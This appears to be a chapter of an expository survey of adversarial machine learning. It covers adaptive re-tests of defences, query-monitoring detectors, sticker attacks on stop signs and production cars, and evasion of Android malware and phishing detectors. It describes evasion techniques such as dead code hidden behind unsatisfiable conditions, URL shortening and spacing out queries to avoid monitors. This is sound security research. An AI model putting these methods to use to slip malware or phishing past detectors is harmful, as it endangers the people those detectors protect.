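### Why assume that the attacker knows the defence?

A defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance fails once the attacker learns how it works. Carlini and Wagner tested how much ignorance protects a detector by giving the attacker its general design but not its parameters or training data. The attacker therefore had to develop the attack on a substitute detector.

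Secrecy did little to hinder attacks on two of the detectors. One detector compared each image with the training images. The attacker built a copy of it from the 5 per cent of the data that the defender had not used, and the attack worked as well as before, with changes of the same size. The other detector switched off parts of the network at random and rejected images on which the answers varied. On digits, 90 per cent of the altered images that fooled the attacker's copy also fooled the original, and making the changes 15 per cent larger raised this to 98 per cent.

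Fenaux and colleagues found a case in which it costs them more. They ran nine transfer attacks, using 181 models as substitutes and targets, to see what happens when the attacker does not know whether the target has had robust training or some other defence. Attackers did better when their substitute matched the target:

- Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, attacks made on undefended substitutes lowered accuracy by 49 points more, on average, than attacks made on the best defended substitute.
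- Against defended models, even the worst defended substitute beat the undefended ones, but only by 4.6 points.

A company with a defended model therefore gains a little by keeping the defence secret. An attacker with two attempts could also send one image made on each kind of substitute. Fenaux and colleagues accept that security should not rest on secrecy alone. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, but think a test should give the attacker at least the model's architecture, its training method and the right to send queries.

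Weak tests produce confident but wrong conclusions, which is another reason to assume a strong attacker. When Carlini and Wagner first tried an adaptive attack on the detector that switches off parts of the network, it still caught 60 per cent of the altered images. They found that their loss varied too much in size for the search to follow, so they rewrote it to fool many fixed versions of the network at once. The attack then succeeded 98 per cent of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the defence worked. They still rate it as the best of the ten, because on CIFAR-10 it made the necessary change about five times larger, although people still could not see it.

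Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Passing an old test is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even if the test was adaptive for the defence it was designed to attack.

The defender also has to show that no attack will work against a deployed defence, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, because an attacker needs only one that does. Tramèr and colleagues thought that adaptive attacks would always need a human designer, but AI agents have since broken some of the defences in *AutoAdvExBench*. Developers therefore have less reason to rely on a shortage of skilled attackers than they did in 2020.

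Athalye and colleagues also reject limits on the attacker's computing power. If an attack takes one second against one defence and ten seconds against another, they do not count the second defence as more robust. A cost model would count the difference, though here it is too small to matter. The two approaches differ in practice when a defence raises the price of an attack from $5 to $5,000, because such a defence may stop most attackers but still fails the worst-case test.

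### The best scores so far

Robust accuracy has risen despite the failures. According to *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, the best catalogued CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 75.28 per cent of test images under AutoAttack at the usual limit of 8/255, and 93.6 per cent of unaltered images. The catalogue's entries date from 2018 to 2024, so a newer model may do better.

Mądry and colleagues' network scored 47 per cent in the 2018 re-test, so the best score has risen by about 28 points, although the two figures come from different attacks. The average over all 98 catalogued models is only 53.44 per cent. Averages are lower on harder tasks, at 46.69 per cent for ImageNet, where the limit is half as large, and 32.12 per cent for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs.

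The best catalogued model therefore still misclassifies one image in four under attack, even within this small perturbation set. True robust accuracy may be even lower. When Tramèr and colleagues compared AutoAttack with their own attacks on four defences, AutoAttack only partly broke two that their attacks broke completely.

### What a broken defence proves

A re-test that breaks a defence shows that its robustness claim is false, but a failed re-test is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because finding the exact maximum of the loss is NP-hard and a better search may still break the defence.

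The counts are not failure rates for defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose one defence for each idea. They also say that some of the techniques may have merit in another form. The three groups share members, including Carlini, who was in all three. This overlap matters less than it would for a survey, because a successful attack shows that a defence fails regardless of who ran it.

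A re-test also cannot show that anyone will mount the attack. Tramèr and colleagues did not believe that any deployed system relied on the thirteen defences they broke. Researchers have since re-tested defences for language models in the same way, and those results too show only what an attacker could do.

### A double standard

Kevin Eykholt and colleagues, from IBM and Stony Brook University, accept in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that the re-tests exposed weak defences, but argue that the field drew the wrong lesson. In research papers, an attack may assume almost any access to the model and needs to succeed only once. A defence has to withstand every attack, including future ones, and may not use anything outside the model, such as account limits or monitoring. All 31 evasion defences in an IBM software library either filter the model's inputs or change how it classifies them.

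Eykholt and colleagues counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and 4 on defences at two major security conferences in 2023. The gap could reflect a double standard or a field in which few defences work. They also quote a reviewer who in 2020 dismissed a defence as "merely a clever version of gradient masking" that just made attacks harder to design. They do not claim that the defence worked, and the reviewer had good reason for suspicion because thermometer encoding had been broken. But a security team would normally welcome a measure that made attacks harder to design, provided that nobody mistook it for a complete defence.

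### A nurse with white-box access

Their main example is a 2023 paper about hospital records, *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records*. A hospital uses a model to flag staff who open patient files without an apparent reason. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who wants to read a particular file and opens others to make the whole pattern look normal. The paper assumes the attacker has white-box access to the model and knows all or part of the hospital's access log.

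Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get the model. IT staff run such systems, and a request for access from ward staff would look odd. The 2023 paper's answer is that attackers can reconstruct a model by querying it. But a nurse has no way to send it queries or see its outputs. An attacker with help from the IT department could bypass the model.

Learning what is in the log is a further obstacle for the attacker. The log records 82,498 accesses in an average week. An attacker who knew all of them hid the target access 77 per cent of the time and the covering accesses 100 per cent. For an attacker who knew 30 per cent of them, or about 24,749, the rates fell to 70 and 25 per cent. Based on a survey finding that a doctor sees 20 patients a day on average, Eykholt and colleagues estimate that the attacker would observe 140 accesses in a seven-day week and would have to work out the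 other 24,609.

The estimate of 140 is crude because it counts one access per patient and leaves out what the attacker sees colleagues do. Even if the true number were ten times higher, the attacker would have under 6 per cent of the entries needed, so the objection would still hold. It applies to this attack as described, but an outsider who stole the model and the log in a data breach would face neither obstacle.

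### Catching the attacker's queries

Eykholt and colleagues also tested a defence that the usual rules exclude, in which a service looks for many nearly identical images sent in a row. Attackers send such sequences when they search for an altered image by querying the service, and ordinary users seldom do. The service can look for them without judging whether any single image is adversarial.

They attacked each of two CIFAR-10 models, one trained normally and one trained adversarially, 100 times with PGD and 100 times with Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's output scores. Three simple detectors compared each new image with the last 50. An attack succeeded only if it caused an error before the detector raised an alert.

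| Model | Attack | Average queries needed with no detector | Attacks caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | PGD | 7 | 51 to 65 |
| robust | PGD | 21 | 87 to 94 |
| normal | Square Attack | 63 | 66 to 83 |
| robust | Square Attack | 72 | 76 to 92 |

The ranges cover the three detectors. Each detector caught more attacks on the robust model because the attacker had to search longer. Robust training and monitoring therefore complement each other, though the field usually treats them as competing approaches.

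The query counts are less certain. Every attack in the simulation succeeded when there was no detector, but in a separate test Square Attack lowered the robust model's accuracy only from 82.6 to 81.3 per cent. Repeated rounds may have let the simulated attacker exceed the normal limit.

An attacker who suspects monitoring can send harmless images between attacking ones. With gaps of 35 harmless rounds, PGD beat one of the detectors on the robust model in 25 trials out of 100, up from 7. Eykholt and colleagues report that the attacker nearly always succeeded with longer gaps. I estimate that gaps of 50 harmless images would add roughly 300 queries for PGD and 700 for Square Attack, which is a small burden unless the service charges for queries or limits them. But the attacker has to guess how many images the detector keeps in memory, and a guess that is too low triggers the alarm.

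Attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts, so the detector has to compare images from all users. The researchers found that this caused no false alarms among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands. But these collections contain few near-copies. A mail filter receives the same newsletter thousands of times, so it would need some other signal to detect attacks.

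Monitoring does nothing against an attacker who prepares the image elsewhere. An attacker with the model's parameters can run PGD on a private copy, so the PGD results apply only if the attacker has to work through the monitored service. Without the parameters, an attacker can send the service ordinary, varied images, train a substitute model on the answers and attack the substitute. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge this route, and agree that the model itself has to be robust against an attacker who arrives with a finished adversarial image.

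## Experiments with images and road signs

The re-tests attacked each defence within the perturbation set its designers had chosen. Real attackers may make other changes, so some researchers have tested whether defences that resist attacks within a norm ball also resist those changes. Others have taken attacks designed on a computer and tried them on printed signs and production cars.

### Changing only the background

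Gilmer and colleagues ran a simple test of this kind on Mądry and colleagues' digit network, which nobody had broken within its L∞ limit of 0.3 despite many attempts. They imagined someone trying to get compromising pictures of a particular person past a social network's filter. Such a picture must still show the victim, but everything else in it can change. To imitate this rule, they allowed any change to an image of a handwritten digit that left the digit clear.

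One attack altered only the background. Every pixel brighter than 0.7 counted as part of the digit, as did all pixels within two steps of such a pixel. The attacker could set the remaining pixels to any value. The network misclassified every altered image.

In another attack, the attacker drew a line across the image at a random angle and tried new lines until the network made an error, which took a median of six queries. The attacker needed no gradient, parameters or training data.

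Training with a larger ε is not a workable defence against these two attacks. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, so turning a black background pixel white is a change of 1, and an L∞ ball of that radius contains every possible image. Even ε = 0.5 is too large. No pixel value is more than 0.5 from the middle of the range, so the attacker can turn any digit into the same plain grey square. To be correct, the network would have to label the square as whichever digit the attacker started from. It can give only one answer, so with ten equally common digits its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10 per cent.

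An L2 limit has the same problem. The images are 28 pixels wide, so a line that turns 28 black pixels white has an L2 size of √28, or about 5.3. If filling in ten pixels turns a certain 3 into an 8, that change has a size of only √10, or about 3.2. Any L2 limit large enough to allow the line would also allow the change from 3 to 8.

Adding lines and altered backgrounds to the training images would probably help against these two attacks, but an attacker could then try something else, such as swapping black and white. Gilmer and colleagues did not test photographs, where finding the background is harder, but they suggest that a motivated attacker could mark it by hand.

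### Attacks that the developer did not foresee

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran a larger test on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They call an attack unforeseen if the developer did not know about it when building the defence. They trained 48 networks against various attacks and measured how robust each network was to other kinds of attack, including simulated snow and fog.

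These attacks still fit the formal definition. In the snow attack, for example, a program A draws snowflakes on the photograph x, and the attacker controls a list of settings δ, such as the brightness of the flakes. The perturbation set is

S(x) = { A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

The norm now limits the settings instead of the pixels. The attacker follows the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, using projected gradient descent or a similar method. The experiment therefore departs from the usual choice of S(x), but it keeps the assumption that the attacker knows the model and maximises its loss.

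Some attacks are much harder to resist than others, so Kang and colleagues adjusted a network's accuracy for the difficulty of the attack. They added up its accuracies at six strengths of the attack, divided by the sum of the best accuracies that training against the same attack had achieved, and multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as one trained against that attack.

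| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Score on L∞ attack | Average score on six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, limit 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, limit 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, best limit tried | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training against small pixel changes gives some protection against unforeseen attacks. With a limit of 4/255, it tripled the average score on those attacks. But raising the limit from 8/255 to 32/255 improved the L∞ score while lowering the unforeseen score by about ten points. A developer who measured only L∞ robustness would have chosen the network that was worse against unforeseen attacks. Training against L∞ and L2 attacks together took twice as much computation as L2 training alone, and raised the best unforeseen score only from 50.7 to 50.9.

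Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote and expanded the paper in 2023 under the same title. They used all 1,000 ImageNet classes and eight main attacks, reported plain accuracy, and ran a human study to check that the altered images kept their meaning.

| Network | Training | Accuracy under L∞ attack at 4/255 | Average accuracy under eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | normal | 0.0% | 1.6% |
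| ResNet-50 | L∞, limit 8/255 | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | L2, limit 5 | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | no training against attacks | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ViT-base | L∞, limit 4/255 | 57.1% | 25.8% |

ResNet-50 is an older design than the other two. The ConvNeXt network failed on every image under the L∞ attack, yet it resisted the unforeseen attacks almost twice as well as the ResNet-50 trained against L∞ changes. A network can therefore resist other changes without scoring well within a norm ball. A high score there may still help, since the robustly trained ViT-base came close to the best network in the study. The best network scored between 27 and 28 per cent and had learned from a very large collection of images without any training against attacks.

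On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues combined L∞ training with PixMix, a method that blends other pictures into the training images. PixMix alone gave 15.0 per cent accuracy under unforeseen attacks, L∞ training at 8/255 gave 41.4 per cent, and the two together gave 47.4 per cent. Most of the benefit came from L∞ training, a form of the norm-ball training that critics consider unrealistic.

Average accuracy across attacks also overstates a network's robustness if the attacker can choose the attack, because an attacker who knows which one works best will use it every time. The ResNet-50 with L2 training kept 39.7 per cent accuracy when the attacker altered the image in the compressed form that JPEG files use, but only 0.3 per cent when the attacker overlaid coloured polygons.

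Researchers invented these attacks or adapted them from other papers, rather than collecting them from people attacking real systems. A low score shows that a network fails on pictures people can still recognise, but not whether a real attacker would use something like adversarial snow. A network with a high score may still fail against a cruder attack that the researchers did not try.

### Newer defences and other norms

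Much recent work uses "unseen" more narrowly. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) describes a purification defence, which cleans up an image before classifying it. Its developers tuned it against L∞ changes. The best version correctly classified 65.11 per cent of CIFAR-10 images under an L1 attack, which limits the sum of all the changes, and 73.57 per cent under an L2 attack. Both unseen attacks stay within norm balls, so these results are little evidence of how the defence would handle lines or snow. Purification also needs careful testing because a long cleaning step can mask the gradient, as it did in a defence that Athalye and colleagues broke.

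*Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) proposes another purification method. It reports that networks trained on attacked images resist only the kinds of attack they were trained on, while purification generalises better across norms. But when only the attack algorithm changed and the L∞ limit stayed at 8/255, the trained networks resisted attacks better than earlier purification methods did. A developer's choice between the two approaches may therefore depend on whether attackers seem more likely to change the norm or only the algorithm.

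*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests L∞-trained networks with twelve attacks across three norms and with common distortions. The paper acknowledges that a gap with the real world remains, since all of these changes are computer-generated. It cites earlier work on networks trained from scratch, in which resistance to artificial distortions correlated only weakly with resistance to natural changes in the data.

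*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) instead proposes updating a trained network when new attacks appear. This suits repeated contests such as spam and malware detection, but it helps only if the defender notices the new attack and can obtain examples of it.

### Stickers on a stop sign

A car's camera photographs a sign from many distances and angles and in varying light, so a pattern computed for one photograph may fail in the next.

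Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed an attack to survive these variations. (Kevin Eykholt later co-wrote *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*.) In essence, the attacker looks for one pattern that works on average over many viewing conditions:

δ_adv = arg min E[ L(θ, v(x + δ), t) ], with δ zero outside the stickers

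Here x is the sign, v is a viewing condition such as a particular viewpoint, t is the wrong label the attacker wants, and E is the average over v. The researchers put the resulting black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their target classifier gave the chosen wrong label for 100 per cent of the images taken in the laboratory and 84.8 per cent of the video frames taken from a moving vehicle. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), the classifier read the stop sign as a speed limit sign.

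A classifier labels a picture of a sign, but a car also has to find the sign in a street scene, which is the job of a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested the same kind of altered sign on detectors and found that it didn't fool them. In 2018, Eykholt and other members of the sticker group published a version that did.

The stickers are easy to notice, and Gilmer and colleagues' point about knocking signs over applies to them too. A vandal could also put a bag over the sign or cover it with a picture of another sign. Signs also blow down in storms, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them, so a self-driving car already needs to cope with missing and false signs, and a sticker attack may achieve little against a car that can.

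One reply is that people notice and repair a fallen sign but may leave a few stickers alone. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety has this advantage. Stickers also leave the sign readable for human drivers, which matters to someone who wants to harm only automated cars. But any alteration that looks like ordinary vandalism has these advantages, so the stickers do not have to be invisible. Neither paper measures how much longer a stickered sign would go unrepaired than a fallen one, which depends on drivers and road crews.

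### Tests on production cars

Early evidence from commercial cars came from single vehicles. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial perception system in real driving conditions, and that the attack did not need access to the system's internals. A result from one car does not show how common the weakness is.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from brands among the fifteen best-selling in the United States. They tried to hide signs from the cars using three published attacks, from 2018, 2019 and 2022. The 2018 attack was the detector version of the stop-sign stickers. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they computed each pattern on two public detectors and hoped it would also work on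 the cars.

One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both. These five pairs of car and sign, with three attacks and two public detectors, made 30 combinations to test. The researchers worked on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons, driving past each altered sign three times at 5 miles per hour. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

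Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67 per cent) worked. The original papers had reported transfer rates of 18.9, 46.1 and 89.8 per cent, an average of 51.6 per cent. The attack with the highest reported rate failed in all ten of its combinations, although its designers had fooled a commercial car with it.

The two successful combinations both hid the stop sign from the same car, which still recognised the altered speed limit signs. The researchers tried six patterns on that car's stop-sign function, and these two worked on all three runs. The average over all the cars is irrelevant to an attacker who wants to fool that car. The attacker could rent the same model, try several patterns and keep one that works. Testing a full set of signs took the researchers a little over two hours per car. Someone who wants to affect whatever traffic comes past would have much less success.

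With only three runs per combination, three failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, if the runs are independent. Wang and colleagues explain that the light would have changed in the time needed for more runs. They also had to recreate all three attacks because none of the original code was public, but their versions did about as well as the originals or better on academic models.

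### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that part of the difference came from software around the detector. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign after it had been hidden for 60 seconds, and kept it in memory until they had passed its position. Ordinary tracking software drops an object within about three seconds.

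Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car has m separate chances to detect a sign on the way, and an attack succeeds at each with probability f. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, it has to succeed only once:

chance of hiding a sign = fᵐ
chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With f = 50 per cent and m = 5, the attacker has a 3 per cent chance of hiding a sign and a 97 per cent chance of faking one. Papers had usually reported the average success rate over all distances, which would be 50 per cent in both cases.

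Wang and colleagues used a more detailed version of this formula to recalculate the success of the three hiding attacks when the attacker knows the detector. They measured success at distances from 0 to 30 metres and averaged the results over typical driving speeds and memory times.

| Attack | Success at its weakest distance | Average success | Success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
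| 2018 | 10.0% (5–10 m) | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| 2019 | 56.6% (5–10 m) | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| 2022 | 3.1% (15–20 m) | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The 2018 attack hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres, but that is little use to an attacker if the car detects and records the sign at 8 metres. The last column is calculated by multiplying the probabilities as if each chance of detection were independent. The pattern and the light stay the same throughout an approach, so detection failures are probably correlated, and the true chance of hiding a sign may be higher.

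Memory also does not explain the pattern of results across the cars. The only car without memory resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor and say they cannot find the other causes without access to the software. The fooled car may, for example, use an older detector or one that its manufacturer tuned to avoid false alarms.

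The low speed may have made the attacks look weaker than they are. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, but only 4.5 seconds at 25, so a car with memory had about five times as long to detect the sign at least once as it would have on the road. The tests also measured what the driver saw on the display, so they do not show whether an automated car would have stopped.

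Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the cars, although their calculations suggest that fake signs are a greater danger than hidden ones. Against a detector with memory, the 2019 attack's poster had an 87.6 per cent chance of producing a false stop sign if the attacker knew the detector, and 64.2 per cent if the attacker relied on transfer. The corresponding chances of hiding a real sign were 45.1 and 12.4 per cent. An attacker who wants cars to see a stop sign can also put up an ordinary one, which needs no computation and should work on any car that recognises stop signs. The computed poster has an advantage only if people do not recognise it as a stop sign.

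## Experiments with malware and phishing pages

Any list of pixel values makes a picture, but most lists of program features don't correspond to a working program. Someone disguising malware or a phishing page has to alter the object itself and keep it working. Distance in feature space is a poor measure of how hard that is, because deleting one essential component may change a single feature and break an app, while adding a component that never runs can change dozens of features without breaking it.

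### The definition for objects that must work

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, restate the definition of an attack for such objects. The feature space contains the lists of numbers that a model receives, and the problem space contains the real apps, documents and web pages. φ(z) denotes the features that a detector computes from an object z.

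A malware detector may check whether an app requests a certain permission or contains a certain web address. Unlike the steps in an image network, these checks have no gradient for an attacker to follow, and nobody can reverse them to turn a list of features into a working app.

The altered object has to meet four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | How the researchers' Android attack meets it |
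|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | the attacker has the means to make the change | it adds code and removes none |
| Preserved behaviour | the object passes the same tests as the original | the added code never runs |
| Plausibility | a person who inspects the object finds it realistic | the added code comes from real apps |
| Robustness to preprocessing | cleaning or filtering does not undo the change | software cannot easily tell that the code is unused |

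Let T be a sequence of changes. The perturbation set now contains real objects:

S(z) = { T(z) : T(z) meets all four conditions }

The attacker's problem is to find

z_adv = arg max L(θ, φ(z′), y), with z′ ranging over S(z)

Pierazzi and colleagues use a margin between class scores in place of the loss. Their attack still searches within a relation between original and modified inputs, so it fits the general definition of an attack. But the relation has no simple formula, and checking whether a modified input is plausible may take a human expert.

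The researchers use the four conditions to criticise earlier attacks. One only added entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components, and a defender could strip out the unused entries before classifying the app. Another broke most of the apps it altered. A third, on Windows malware, inserted system calls that did nothing, and left traces that a defender could find without machine learning.

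Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that if no permitted change to the features fools the classifier, no real object can fool it either, because every change to an object is also a change to its features. A robustness proof in feature space therefore covers real apps too if it includes every list of features an attacker can produce, but a small norm ball usually leaves many of them out.

A list of features that fools the classifier is enough for a real attack if the attacker can set each feature to any value without affecting the others. Attackers can do this with pixels in an image file, but seldom with code.

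### Features the attacker did not choose

Suppose a detector adds up weights, as the spam filter did, and blocks any app whose total is above zero. A malicious app scores 0.6. Legitimate apps often contain a certain settings screen, which has a weight of −0.8. Adding that screen alone would lower the total to −0.2, and the app would pass.

To add the feature to a real app, the attacker copies the screen's code from a legitimate app and places it behind a condition that is never true. The attacker also has to copy the other code that the screen needs to work. The table shows what happens in two malicious apps that both start at 0.6. Each feature counts only once, so adding one that the app already has makes no difference.

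| Feature in the copied code | Weight | Effect in app A | Effect in app B |
|---|---|---|---|
| settings screen | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| background service | +0.3 | +0.3 | already present |
| network permission | +0.2 | +0.2 | already present |
| web address | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| New total | | 0.2, blocked | −0.3, passes |

Pierazzi and colleagues call the service, the permission and the address side-effect features. If δ is the change the attacker wanted and η the side effects, the altered app has the features

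φ(z′) = φ(z) + δ + η

Side effects can help or hurt the attacker, and the same code can have different side effects in different apps. There is usually no formula for the side effects η, so an attacker has to build the modified app and measure them.

### The Android experiment

The researchers attacked DREBIN, a 2014 malware detector that adds up weights in this way, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of it. They assumed that the attacker knows every weight.

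The researchers began with the 500 features that pointed most strongly to a legitimate app. For each feature, they cut up to five pieces of code containing it from real apps. They pasted every piece into a nearly empty app to see which other features came with it, and threw away the pieces that made an app look more malicious overall. For each malicious app, they then chose the most helpful pieces, one after another, until the predicted score was low enough. They rejected any piece that added a dangerous permission or more than one new permission.

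The condition in front of the added code always had to be false, but software that removes unused code had to be unable to detect this. Pierazzi and colleagues built the condition from random 3-SAT formulas with about 184 clauses on 40 variables, which almost never have a solution. They tried 100 million of these, and none came out true. To prove that the code never runs, an analyser would have to solve the same kind of problem that makes exact robustness proofs slow.

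The dataset contained about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, a tenth of them malicious. The researchers attacked only the malware that each detector had caught. They ran a low-confidence attack, which moves the malware's score just past the detector's threshold, and a high-confidence attack, which gives it a score typical of a legitimate app.

| Detector | Malware caught before the attack | Evaded, low confidence | Evaded, high confidence |
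|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 5,330 of 5,952 | 89.5% | 85.0% |
| Sec-SVM | 4,108 of 5,952 | 80.4% | 73.3% |

The paper reports a success rate of 100 per cent because it leaves out apps on which the code-copying tool crashed. In the table, those crashes count as failures. A determined attacker could fix the bugs in the research tool that caused them, so the attack's potential success rate is between the two figures.

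Sec-SVM spreads its weights evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. This makes it more robust by the usual measure of distance. But a program does the copying, usually in under 100 seconds per app, and the extra features take the attacker very little effort. Sec-SVM also missed 31 per cent of the malware before any attack, compared with 10 per cent for DREBIN.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. They concern two linear detectors that analyse apps without running them. The experiments also assume that the attacker knows the weights perfectly, which favours the attacker as much here as in any norm-ball experiment. The researchers checked that the altered apps installed and started, but did not test every malicious function.

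A criminal might also prefer ordinary obfuscation, which scrambles code to hide what it does. Pierazzi and colleagues reply that antivirus companies often treat scrambled code as a warning sign in itself, and that a service disguising malware in bulk would want to avoid obfuscation. They offer no evidence that such a service exists.

### Where a phisher can act

A phishing page imitates a real website, such as a bank's, to collect passwords. In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) studied how a phisher with little to spend could attack the detectors that look for such pages. A page loses its value once it is on a blocklist, and a visitor who reaches it may not type anything in. The payoff inequality therefore favours changes to the page that take only minutes.

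They distinguish three places where an attacker can interfere.

| Place | Access the attacker needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Website | only the attacker's own page | shorten the page's address |
| Preprocessing | write access to the code that computes features | make it record a 40-character address as 20 characters long |
| Model input | write access after all integrity checks | record an address length of zero |

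The attacker in the main experiment works only on the website. They guess that the detector uses the length of the address and the share of links that lead to other sites, but they know nothing else about it, send it no queries and never learn whether the page evaded detection. A few lines of code are enough to shorten the address with a link-shortening service and either add invisible links to real or nonexistent pages on the same site or disguise the links that lead to other sites.

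Apruzzese and colleagues built 18 detectors, one for each combination of two collections of pages, three learning algorithms and three sets of features (from the address, the HTML code, or both). They attacked each detector in 12 ways and repeated everything on 50 random splits of the data.

The effect of the low-effort changes varied widely between detectors that used both kinds of features. On the DeltaPhish collection, logistic regression caught 86 per cent of the original pages but only 36 per cent of the altered ones. The detection rates of a neural network and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, fell from nearly 95 per cent to about 80. On the other collection, Zenodo, the random forest showed no statistically significant drop (p = 0.22). The paper calls such detectors immune, which is too strong, because a non-significant result does not prove that the changes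 had no effect.

Sometimes the changes made detection more likely, which an attacker who gets no feedback would not discover. A random forest that used only addresses caught 56 per cent of the original DeltaPhish pages and about 84 per cent of the altered ones, because it happened to score shortened addresses as more suspicious.

Attackers who could write to the model's input did far more damage. On DeltaPhish, the detectors that used only HTML features missed every page when the attacker reversed those features directly. The easy change to the links lowered the random forest's detection rate by only about 10 per cent. Even a small drop can matter, though, because phishers create thousands of pages a day and can make such changes with almost no effort.

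### A dispute about feature-space attacks

The experiment also led Apruzzese and colleagues to defend older papers that altered features directly. Pierazzi and colleagues regard such results as unreliable because there may be no real page with those features. *SpacePhish* argues that an attacker with write access to the detector does not need such a page. For example, someone who has taken over a victim's computer could interfere with a detector that runs in the browser.

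This makes the older attacks possible but does little to make them likely. An attacker who can rewrite the model's input on that computer could probably also change its output, or steal the passwords without a phishing page. Experiments provide a stronger argument for the older papers. When Apruzzese and colleagues tried to predict the features that a real change would produce, the simulated and real attacks sometimes had similar effects. In other cases the prediction was wrong, and the simulated attack was less effective than the real one against one neural network.

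### Thirty queries

The phisher in *SpacePhish* guesses once. Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023), in *Raze to the Ground*, gave the attacker better tools and feedback.

The researchers first worked out how each HTML feature behaves. One feature counts in a page's favour if fewer than 15 per cent of its links, images and similar elements come from other sites. A page with 12 external elements and 3 internal ones would need 66 more internal ones to get below that limit. But internal links count against the page in a second feature, so adding them improves the first feature and can worsen the second.

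Montaruli and colleagues then designed 14 further changes to the code that leave the page looking and working as before. Their program tries combinations of changes and keeps those that lower the detector's phishing score. It uses no gradient and needs no information about which features the detector uses. They report that it completely evaded the detectors from *SpacePhish* with 30 queries.

Some detectors in the earlier experiment were therefore robust largely because the attacker knew little. However, the new attack requires a numerical score after each query. Some commercial services return one, but a phisher who sends out links does not know which detector each victim has, let alone what score it gave.

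### A contest scored by queries

The 2021 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) offered attackers the same kind of access. The organisers gave each team ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Contestants could not inspect the detectors, but they could submit any page and see the phishing probability each detector assigned to it. An evasion counted if that probability fell below 0.1. The organisers ranked teams by their number of successful evasions and broke ties in favour of the team that had made fewer queries.

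Four teams managed all 70 evasions, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. If queries measure effort, the winners did about half as much work as the third-place team and a thirtieth as much as the fourth-place team.

According to the contest's records, however, the third-placed team was one person, who made a first submission on day 5 and had finished by day 12, before any of the other three teams. The winners were two researchers from the security company Kaspersky, who sent their last submission on day 42, the final day. They had planned to copy the detectors by querying them heavily. When they saw on the public leaderboard that the leading team had needed only a few hundred queries, they switched to making elaborate changes to the HTML, using their knowledge of how web pages work. The fourth-placed team seems to have largely automated its search.

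A low query count can therefore mean that the attacker used skill and time to save queries. Suppose a query costs one cent and an hour of expert work costs $50. The winners used 9,662 fewer queries than the fourth-placed team, which would save $96.62, or less than the cost of two hours of expert work. Few attackers outside a contest would wait a month to save that much.

Calendar days are a crude measure of work as well. The winners spent some of that time waiting to see what others did, and nobody recorded either team's hours. The contest also had no account suspensions to discourage queries, and it rewarded low query counts for their own sake.

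MLSEC contestants had a real task and no access to a gradient, so the competition was closer to practice than most laboratory experiments. But they were mostly security enthusiasts competing for rank. They had a numerical score to guide them, and their pages did not have to deceive anyone or earn money.

### Pricing each change

Another way to measure an attack is to assign a cost to each change. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) does this for a standard collection of 11,055 websites. Each site has 30 features, scored −1 if they suggest phishing, 0 if they are neutral and +1 if they suggest a legitimate site. The attacker may only raise these values.

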